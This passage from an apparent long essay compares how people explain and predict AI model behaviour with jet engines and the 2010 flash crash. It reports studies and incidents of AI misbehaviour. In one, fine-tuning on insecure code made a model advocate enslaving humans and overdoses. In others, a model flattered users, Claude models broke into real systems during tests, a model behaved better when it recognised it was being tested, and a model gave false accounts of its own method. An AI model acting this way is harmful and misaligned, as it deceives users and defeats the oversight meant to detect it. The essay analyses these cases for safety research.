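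Cammarata's 90 per cent counts neurons one at a time, according to whether each has a main job. Hilton's figure is about the model's inner workings as a whole and is best read as a judgement of scale. The number of neuron pairs shows how someone could arrive at such a small figure. The 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B make about 1.3 trillion pairs. If researchers had labelled every neuron and explained how the neurons in 100 million of those pairs work together, they would have covered less than 0.01 per cent of the pairs.

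This sum understates how much Cammarata has explained in one way, because most pairs of neurons probably have little to do with each other and need no explanation. But it also leaves out a lot that does need explaining, since many behaviours depend on more than two neurons, and his percentage covers only the neurons and not other parts of the model, such as attention.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata that there is probably no superposition in the neurons themselves, since overlapping patterns there would cause too much interference. But she expects something like it in the running totals that the layers share. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 1.3 million neurons all add to 5,376 such totals, so their outputs have to overlap. A neuron's label could then be correct while its effects on later neurons remained hard to follow.

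Researchers who know what two patterns in a model's activations do separately cannot assume that they know what the patterns do together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations to push it towards a particular task. Each worked well alone, but when he added both at once, the model did a third, unrelated task. He also trained a single vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so they may be nothing like the patterns a model normally uses.

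Biologists are in a similar position with the worm *C. elegans*. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) points out that they have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the worm does and why. AI researchers are better off in one respect, because a model's weights give the strength of each connection and the worm's diagram doesn't, but they have several thousand times as many neurons to explain.

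Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai plan to check his 90 per cent figure with their own labelling study. Hilton's figure is harder to check, because researchers haven't agreed on what the whole would consist of. It might be more useful for researchers to collect a few hundred errors they haven't studied, such as wrong dates in summaries of contracts, and count how many they can correct by changing the part of the model they think is responsible.

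## How well model behaviour is predicted, and what incident reports could explain

Developers can't say what most combinations of neurons in a model do, but they can forecast some of its results before they train it. The most reliable forecasts are of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law as models get more parameters, text or computing power. When there was plenty of text, for example, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent.

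DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) combines model size and amount of text in one formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because nobody can be certain how a sentence like "My favourite colour is" will end. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the constants to their losses, which gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

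DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. For a similar amount of computing power, it could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Smaller model: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

So a model a quarter of Gopher's size should predict text better. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

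In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, refitted the formula to data they had read off DeepMind's charts and got quite different constants, including E = 1.82. Their constants give 2.00 and 1.97 for the two losses, so the forecasts hardly change. But the most that any model could improve on Chinchilla's loss drops from about 0.25 with DeepMind's constants to about 0.16 with Epoch's. People can evidently make good forecasts with a formula while being wrong about what its terms stand for.

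*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that fill in blanks throughout a passage instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents were similar, but for a fixed amount of computation, the best results came from training a smaller model on 2.2 to 6.7 times more text. Because the formula fits both kinds of model, we can't learn much from it about how either works.

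OpenAI reported a more ambitious forecast in 2023. Soon after it started training GPT-4, it fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

But a loss forecast leaves out most of what users care about. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, even if it had turned out badly. Earlier models did worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than its predecessors.

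Researchers disagree on why loss follows a power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If rarer skills become less useful at a suitable rate, the total loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill quite suddenly. People forecasting loss would then be like Weaver's life insurers, who can predict only the total.

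### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a measure closer to what people use models for, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 110 days.

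This trend has held up well enough to be useful, but its rate has changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Suppose someone in March 2025 had started from one hour and assumed a doubling every 210 days. By November 2026, about 610 days later, they would have expected

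2^(610/210) ≈ 7.5 hours,

which is less than a third of what METR found.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Different ways of doing this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its estimates became more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake in its analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

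A time horizon is also an average over a particular kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even among programming tasks, a customer can't tell from a 27-hour horizon whether her own 27-hour task is in the half that the model can do.

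### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
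| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open maths problem in about 2054 | AI researchers (median) | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue may also prove too high.

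It is a bit strong to say that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7 per cent. The same forecasters were fairly close on two other tests but missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking. How good the forecasts look depends partly on who made them and for which test.

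Todd attributes his mistakes to not knowing, early in 2025, whether progress would stay as fast as it had become after 2024 or return to the older rate. He often forecast something in between. Someone who knew why progress had sped up might have done better, but that knowledge would mostly be about training methods and spending, and wouldn't require knowing how any particular model works.

### Insecure code and villains

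A forecaster who correctly predicts a model's score on a maths test may still fail to foresee that it will praise Hitler. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also unexpectedly began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

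Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. On eight questions the researchers selected, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the ordinary GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same behaviour. It didn't appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the effect, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving the code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

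Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of a failed prediction than later recollections, because people who have learned a result often feel that they expected it all along.

In June 2025, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which gave part of an explanation. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad examples, and found that several features had become more active. The feature that best distinguished the misaligned models normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned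 model made such answers less common.

This makes the original result easier to explain. GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of fiction and history with villains in it, and had learned a pattern that fits villains whatever they are talking about. An assistant that quietly hands over unsafe code fits that pattern too. Training on the code strengthened the pattern, which then affected the model's answers about boredom or politics.

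OpenAI's researchers also found that the villain feature could give early warning of misalignment, because in some models trained on only a small share of bad examples, it became more active before the usual questions revealed any harmful answers. They found that further training on a hundred or so good examples was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

The explanation is still partial. The researchers identified a feature and showed that changing it changes the answers, but they didn't trace how a flaw in a piece of code activates the feature, or which later neurons turn it into advice about sleeping pills. It also isn't obvious why training made the model worse in general rather than only at code. In July 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues offered one reason. They trained a model to give bad medical advice while behaving well otherwise, but only by penalising it for changing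 on other subjects. This narrow solution needed larger changes to the model to do equally well on the training examples, so training tends to find the general solution first.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the behaviour as the erosion of earlier safety training, in which the model loses good habits rather than adopting a villain's. Both accounts could be partly right, but OpenAI's researchers found the same effect in models that had never had safety training, which is hard to explain by erosion alone.

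### A model that flattered its users

A company reporting on an incident has a strong reason to look for the cause, and it has access to everything it needs. The cause could be in ordinary code, the model's training, or the model's internal mechanism. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery of one version of GPT-4o to its training.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people and also encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

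In this stage of training, the model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A made-up example shows how that could go wrong. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent, the frank answer wins:

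Frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

Flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

If the two signals count equally, the frank answer gets 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7. Training now rewards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, among other things. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an "early assessment".

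Restoring the old version stopped the flattery, which confirms that something in the update caused it but doesn't show which part. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with each combination of the changes, though even three changes would make eight combinations. It didn't report doing this or examining the model's features or circuits. OpenAI explained why training would favour flattery but not how the trained model produces it, much as natural selection explains why animals have hearts but not how hearts pump blood.

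OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. So OpenAI arguably had what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, but did not know when flattery would become a problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests was designed to measure flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of people being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

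### Three bugs in the machinery around a model

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the software and settings that Anthropic uses to run its models, rather than to the weights or training.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

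The second was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To choose each token, Anthropic's program first found the most probable ones, using several chips at once. Some steps used numbers with 16 binary digits and others used 32. The usual 16-digit format rounds probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 to about 0.4004, so two tokens could be tied in one step but not in another. Such mismatches sometimes made the program drop the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, and whether it did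 could depend on what the chip had just been doing or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's engineers then debugged the fault in the usual way. They wrote a short program that reproduced it, found that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and replaced the fast method with an exact one. They could give a full mechanistic explanation because people had written the faulty code. They didn't need to know why Claude assigns one word a higher probability than another, only that the program should not discard the most probable word.

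Even this report has gaps. Anthropic suspected that the third bug had also affected Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there, and removed the new code from that model as a precaution. The company also didn't explain why servers set up for long requests gave worse answers to short ones. The cause might simply be the servers' settings, or it might be how the model itself handles text of different lengths.

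The bugs were ordinary software faults, but they were hard to notice for weeks because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its scores on Anthropic's tests hardly changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott made a similar observation about models that kept working after researchers removed whole layers.

Customers can't check such explanations themselves, so they have to trust the company both to understand its tool and to tell them the truth about it. In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem after users complained about the performance of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) quotes one user who accused the company of having "gaslit" its users and another who doubted that it had found every problem.

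### When the setting and the model both contribute

It isn't always easy to separate the model from the system around it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It later discovered it had missed some records, found the fourth case, and widened the search to about 481 million records without finding any others as serious.

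Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from this explanation, and that Amodei admitted Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

On Woodward's view, a cause is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. With the right setting, the models couldn't have reached anyone's systems. But a model that checked whether its targets were real might not have broken into them either. These explanations can both be correct, and which is more useful depends on what people want to change. An engineer can find a wrong setting in an afternoon, but finding out why a model carried on would require studying the model.

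### A judgement of low risk

Companies also have to predict incidents. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument relies partly on the claims that the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities" and that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and judged that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly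 brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything.

Evaluators can judge a model low-risk because its abilities are limited, even if they can't explain its mechanism. But that judgement soon goes out of date. By METR's measurements, the length of task that models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months, so a judgement about July's models is weak evidence about those of the following spring. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk from July's models low, this time for risk from AI speeding up AI research. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

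The obvious alternative is to test a model many times and see whether it misbehaves. If it behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 10,000, since

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

For a model that handles a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 300 incidents a day. The calculation also depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument. The researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply teach models to do well on the companies' alignment tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

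In principle, someone who understood the mechanism could check, without waiting for the model to misbehave, whether it had the parts that would lead it to do so and whether those parts became active outside tests.

### Which combinations actually occur

These cases fill some cells of the grid of explanation and prediction much better than others:

| | People predicted it | People didn't predict it |
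|---|---|---|
| People can explain it | None of these cases | Anthropic's three bugs; partly, the flattery and the insecure-code results |
| People can't explain it | GPT-4's loss; roughly, the growth in time horizons | The speed of progress in maths; GPT-4's success with the bets |

METR's judgement belongs at the bottom left for now, as a prediction without a mechanism that nothing has yet contradicted.

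People mostly predict totals and averages, and mostly explain particular events after something has gone wrong. Of the explanations at the top right, only the one for the insecure-code results came from looking at a model's features. The bugs were in code that people had written, and OpenAI attributed the flattery to how it had trained the model.

The top-left cell is not always empty. Anthropic's researchers correctly predicted the effect of swapping Texas for California inside Claude, but they chose that change themselves. It would be more impressive to look inside a new model and forecast a harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet. OpenAI's villain feature comes closest because it became active before the harmful answers appeared, although the researchers already knew what sort of behaviour to expect.

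## Whether frontier models differ in kind from jet engines and markets

METR judged Anthropic's models low-risk without being able to explain how they work. Aviation regulators approve jet engines knowing what every part is for, even though engineers can't calculate everything that happens inside one. Financial regulators oversee markets that nobody designed as a whole or can rerun. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If they resemble engines or markets in the ways that matter, people already have useful experience of relying on such things, but that experience may be a poor guide if the models differ in kind from both.

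### What engineers know about a jet engine

Cilliers chose the jumbo jet as his example of a merely complicated system, and its engines fit that description. A fan at the front draws in air. On a modern airliner, most of this air flows around the engine's core and provides most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where rotating blades compress it, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins turbines on its way out. The turbines drive the fan and the compressor through shafts, which keeps the process going. Someone at the manufacturer can say what each part is for and how much heat and force it can take.

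The flame is harder to explain. Gas in the combustion chamber breaks up into eddies of many sizes, and fuel burns where the smallest ones mix it with air. Engineers know the equations for the flow but can't afford to solve them in full. As a rough rule, the number of points a simulation needs grows with the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow is. For a Reynolds number of 100,000, that is

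100,000^(9/4) ≈ 180 billion points,

and the program has to update every point thousands of times to cover a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore simulate the larger eddies and use approximate formulas for the rest, with constants they have fitted to experiments. They also depend on tests and on data from earlier engines to judge, for example, whether a flame that goes out at high altitude will relight.

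Engine makers rely on some things they can't derive from theory, but they know the function of the part that theory doesn't fully explain. If a combustion chamber burns unevenly, engineers know what it should be doing and where to put their instruments.

### Birds and broken blades

Regulators deal with much of the remaining uncertainty by requiring tests. The US rule on bird strikes appears in eCFR's *Bird ingestion*, part of the government's online collection of regulations. For the largest engines, with an air inlet more than about 2.4 metres wide, it includes these tests:

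| Test | Birds | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One of 3.65 kg, at 200 knots | It may shut down, but it must do so safely |
| Flock of medium birds | Four of 1.15 kg, within about a second | Lose no more than 25% of its thrust for any length of time, and run for another 20 minutes |
| Large flocking bird | One of 2.5 kg, at 200 knots | Keep at least half its maximum take-off thrust for 14 minutes, and run for 20 |

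The tester must aim the large single bird at the most vulnerable exposed spot on the front blades. If a manufacturer can't show that an engine meets the rule, the engine's documents must restrict it to aircraft where no bird can reach the engine. The eCFR also has a section on engine ratings and operating limitations, so an airline knows the conditions for which the regulator approved each engine.

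The list of tests has not always been good enough. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), the rules didn't specifically cover flocking birds heavier than 1.15 kilograms until 2007. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 leaving New York flew into a flock of Canada geese, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. The engines had passed the tests that applied to them, but regulators had required those tests at take-off power, when the fan spins fast and throws much of a bird outwards, away from the core. The A320 was already climbing, so more of each goose could get into the core because the plane was moving faster and its fans were turning more slowly.

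In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a bird-ingestion test at climbing speed, with the bird aimed so that as much of it as possible enters the engine's core. The test still uses a bird of at most 1.15 kilograms, about a third the weight of a Canada goose. The FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards* lists the versions of the rule since 1965 alongside the major accidents of 1960, 1975 and 2009. Engineers understood the engines throughout, but they sometimes learned which conditions mattered only after an accident.

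In another test, the manufacturer runs an engine at its maximum permitted speed and makes the most critical blade fail. The engine must then contain the debris without catching fire or breaking its mountings for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage shuts it down. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, even specifies where the blade must break.

European regulators also accept evidence from similar engines, or other suitable evidence, instead of a full test. According to *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy* (Turnberg, 2012), a presentation by an FAA official, US policy was stricter and let manufacturers use calculations only for engines derived from one that had already passed. Turnberg lists several things that are hard to model, including how the blade and casing break up and how quickly the damaged engine slows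 down.

Manufacturers must also make their predictions before the test. If a prediction is slightly wrong, they may improve the model, but Turnberg wants the changes to come from physics, "not tweaks to give better answers". Like Douglas's rule about new predictions, this guards against explanations that fit only the cases their author has already seen.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Regulators can't deliberately disrupt a market to see how it responds, the way engineers test a jet engine by firing birds into it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and people have argued about the cause ever since.

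The trouble centred on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2.32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, an investment company began using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If that volume rose from 50,000 contracts to 150,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 4,500 to 13,500.

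This would have been reasonable if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But fast-trading firms were passing many of the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1 per cent of what they had offered that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. Among individual shares, someone paid almost $100,000 for one share of Apple, and Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later.

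The two US market regulators released their findings on 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They blamed the large sale, the way the program carried it out and the shortage of buyers. Fast traders at first bought a net total of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes. Other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. This is a respectable mechanistic explanation, with parts, activities and a sequence of events.

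Later researchers accepted some of it and disputed the rest. Using records of every E-mini trade, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the fastest traders didn't change their usual pattern as prices fell. Those traders and the slower market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had stayed calm.

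Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the links between exchanges. Normally, traders buy where the price is lower and sell where it is higher, so buyers everywhere help absorb a large sale. They found signs that this trading had broken down, leaving the seller dependent on local buyers. An INSEAD Knowledge article about their work reports that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were the first to crash.

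In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it highly unlikely that he caused it. They examined the whole list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea doesn't show that his orders were necessary for the crash.

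Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a large share fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices started to recover. The exchange's five-second pause had ended only shortly before, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. The delay may also have been only a symptom of the heavy trading. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can replay the afternoon, and researchers don't have the programs that traders were using. Researchers therefore have to use a simulation to study whether the crash would have happened without the large sale.

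### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where about half the reactor core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, four things went wrong there. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but they interacted in a way nobody had foreseen.

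Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable, though rare. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that people don't expect or can't see. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that people can see why it failed. Universities are complex, but their loose coupling lets someone take over from an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. The entry describes jet engines as less complex, in Perrow's sense, than the piston engines that came before them, so newer technology isn't always harder to understand.

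Perrow's 1984 book didn't cover financial markets, but Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, argue that the 2010 crash fits his theory well. Thousands of programs were reacting to the same list of orders, some within millionths of a second. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if the data looked wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but it took buyers out of the market when sellers most needed them. Perrow had warned that safety devices can create new interactions.

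A review published by the UK Government suggests that people might be unable to predict the behaviour of the whole financial system even if they knew everything about its parts. Even after the 2010 crash, people continued to disagree about how to explain it.

A frontier model has complex interactions, but how tightly coupled it is depends on how people use it. A solicitor who asks a model to draft a letter can read the letter before she sends it. An agent that runs on the same model and has access to her email and bank account may send the letter and pay the bill before she sees either. Companies can therefore reduce the risk of one of Perrow's accidents without explaining the model, by putting a delay or a person between its output and the outside world.

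### Five arguments that models are different

The strongest version of the claim that AI differs in kind is that it can't be explained at all. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* calls many AI systems "fundamentally unexplainable and unpredictable" because of their size and the way training sets their parameters. The circuits that researchers have already found make "fundamentally" hard to defend. Five more specific arguments are stronger.

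Every blade in a jet engine has a designer and a purpose, but no neuron in a language model has either. Markets are closer to models in this respect. Hayek liked to quote the philosopher Adam Ferguson's description of institutions that are the result of human action but not of human design. But the people in a market have purposes, and an investigator can ask a trader why he sold. This is becoming less reliable because some of the parts of today's markets are trained models. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that has relied entirely on machine learning for its trading since 2014. Its system develops strategies from data.

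**Language models have an open range of uses.** A jet engine pushes an aircraft within documented limits. People use one language model, with the same weights, to translate a poem, check a contract and control a web browser, and its developer can't list all the conditions in which it will be used. Markets are in between, since anyone may trade for any reason but can only buy or sell what the exchange offers. An ordinary computer has an equally open range of uses, but its owner adds a separate program for each job, and someone designed each program.

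Before the Hudson accident, engine testers had to consider only a few quantities, such as a bird's weight, its speed and how fast the fan was turning, and they still missed an important combination. Developers of a general-purpose model can't even list all the quantities they would need to consider.

**Behaviour can change during a test.** An engine cannot detect that it is on a test stand, but engineers can build a machine that does. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Markets also change under scrutiny, though nobody programs them to. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once the authorities use them for control, because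 people adjust.

Unlike jet engines and markets, frontier models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic's September 2025 report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the model saying during some tests that it thought it was being tested. The researchers found patterns of activity connected with this suspicion and suppressed them, an experiment no one could do on a trader in a market. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

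**A model can describe itself wrongly.** Jet engines and markets can also produce false readings. In 1982 an Air Florida jet crashed into a bridge in Washington after ice blocked the pressure sensors in its engines, so that the gauges showed take-off thrust when the engines were producing only about three-quarters of it. In the 2010 stock market crash, traders were reading delayed prices. But a blocked sensor gives one wrong number, which an engineer can trace, whereas a model can give a fluent account of a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it explained how it had added two numbers.

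People give false explanations too. AI Frontiers quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Giving false explanations therefore sets models apart from engines and other familiar tools, but not from people.

**AI models change faster than jet engines but more slowly than markets.** The family of engines on the Hudson A320 was first approved in 1979 and is still flying, so engineers have had decades to learn how it wears out. AI companies replace their models much sooner, and Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. In markets, traders change their strategies all the time, and a method soon stops making money once everyone has noticed it. The rules change too. US regulators began introducing new trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010, more than three months before they published their explanation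 of the crash. The market of 6 May no longer exists to be studied, but a company can keep a retired model's weights indefinitely and study them whenever it likes.

### The case for models being the easiest to study

That last difference is part of a good argument against treating models as uniquely mysterious. Researchers with full access can copy a model, rerun it, record every number inside it and change any of those numbers. Nobody can copy a market. Nobody can do all of these things with an engine either, because sensors can't measure every eddy in a flame, and a test that releases a blade can wreck an engine worth millions of dollars.

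If the 2010 market had been a neural network, an investigator could have rerun the afternoon without the large sale, keeping everything else the same, and then rerun it with the sale but without Sarao's orders. A day of such tests might have settled arguments that lasted for years.

People have used this access to alter models and find faults in ways that would otherwise be impossible. Anthropic's researchers once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and challenged four others to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed.

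The argument has limits. The exercise used a planted fault, so it doesn't show how well the teams would do with one that nobody planted. The successful teams could search both the model and its training data, whereas most people outside the companies are in the fourth team's position when they use a closed model. An agent's surroundings are also much harder to copy than its weights. If an agent emailed a supplier, for example, researchers can rerun the model but can't recreate the exchange with the supplier.

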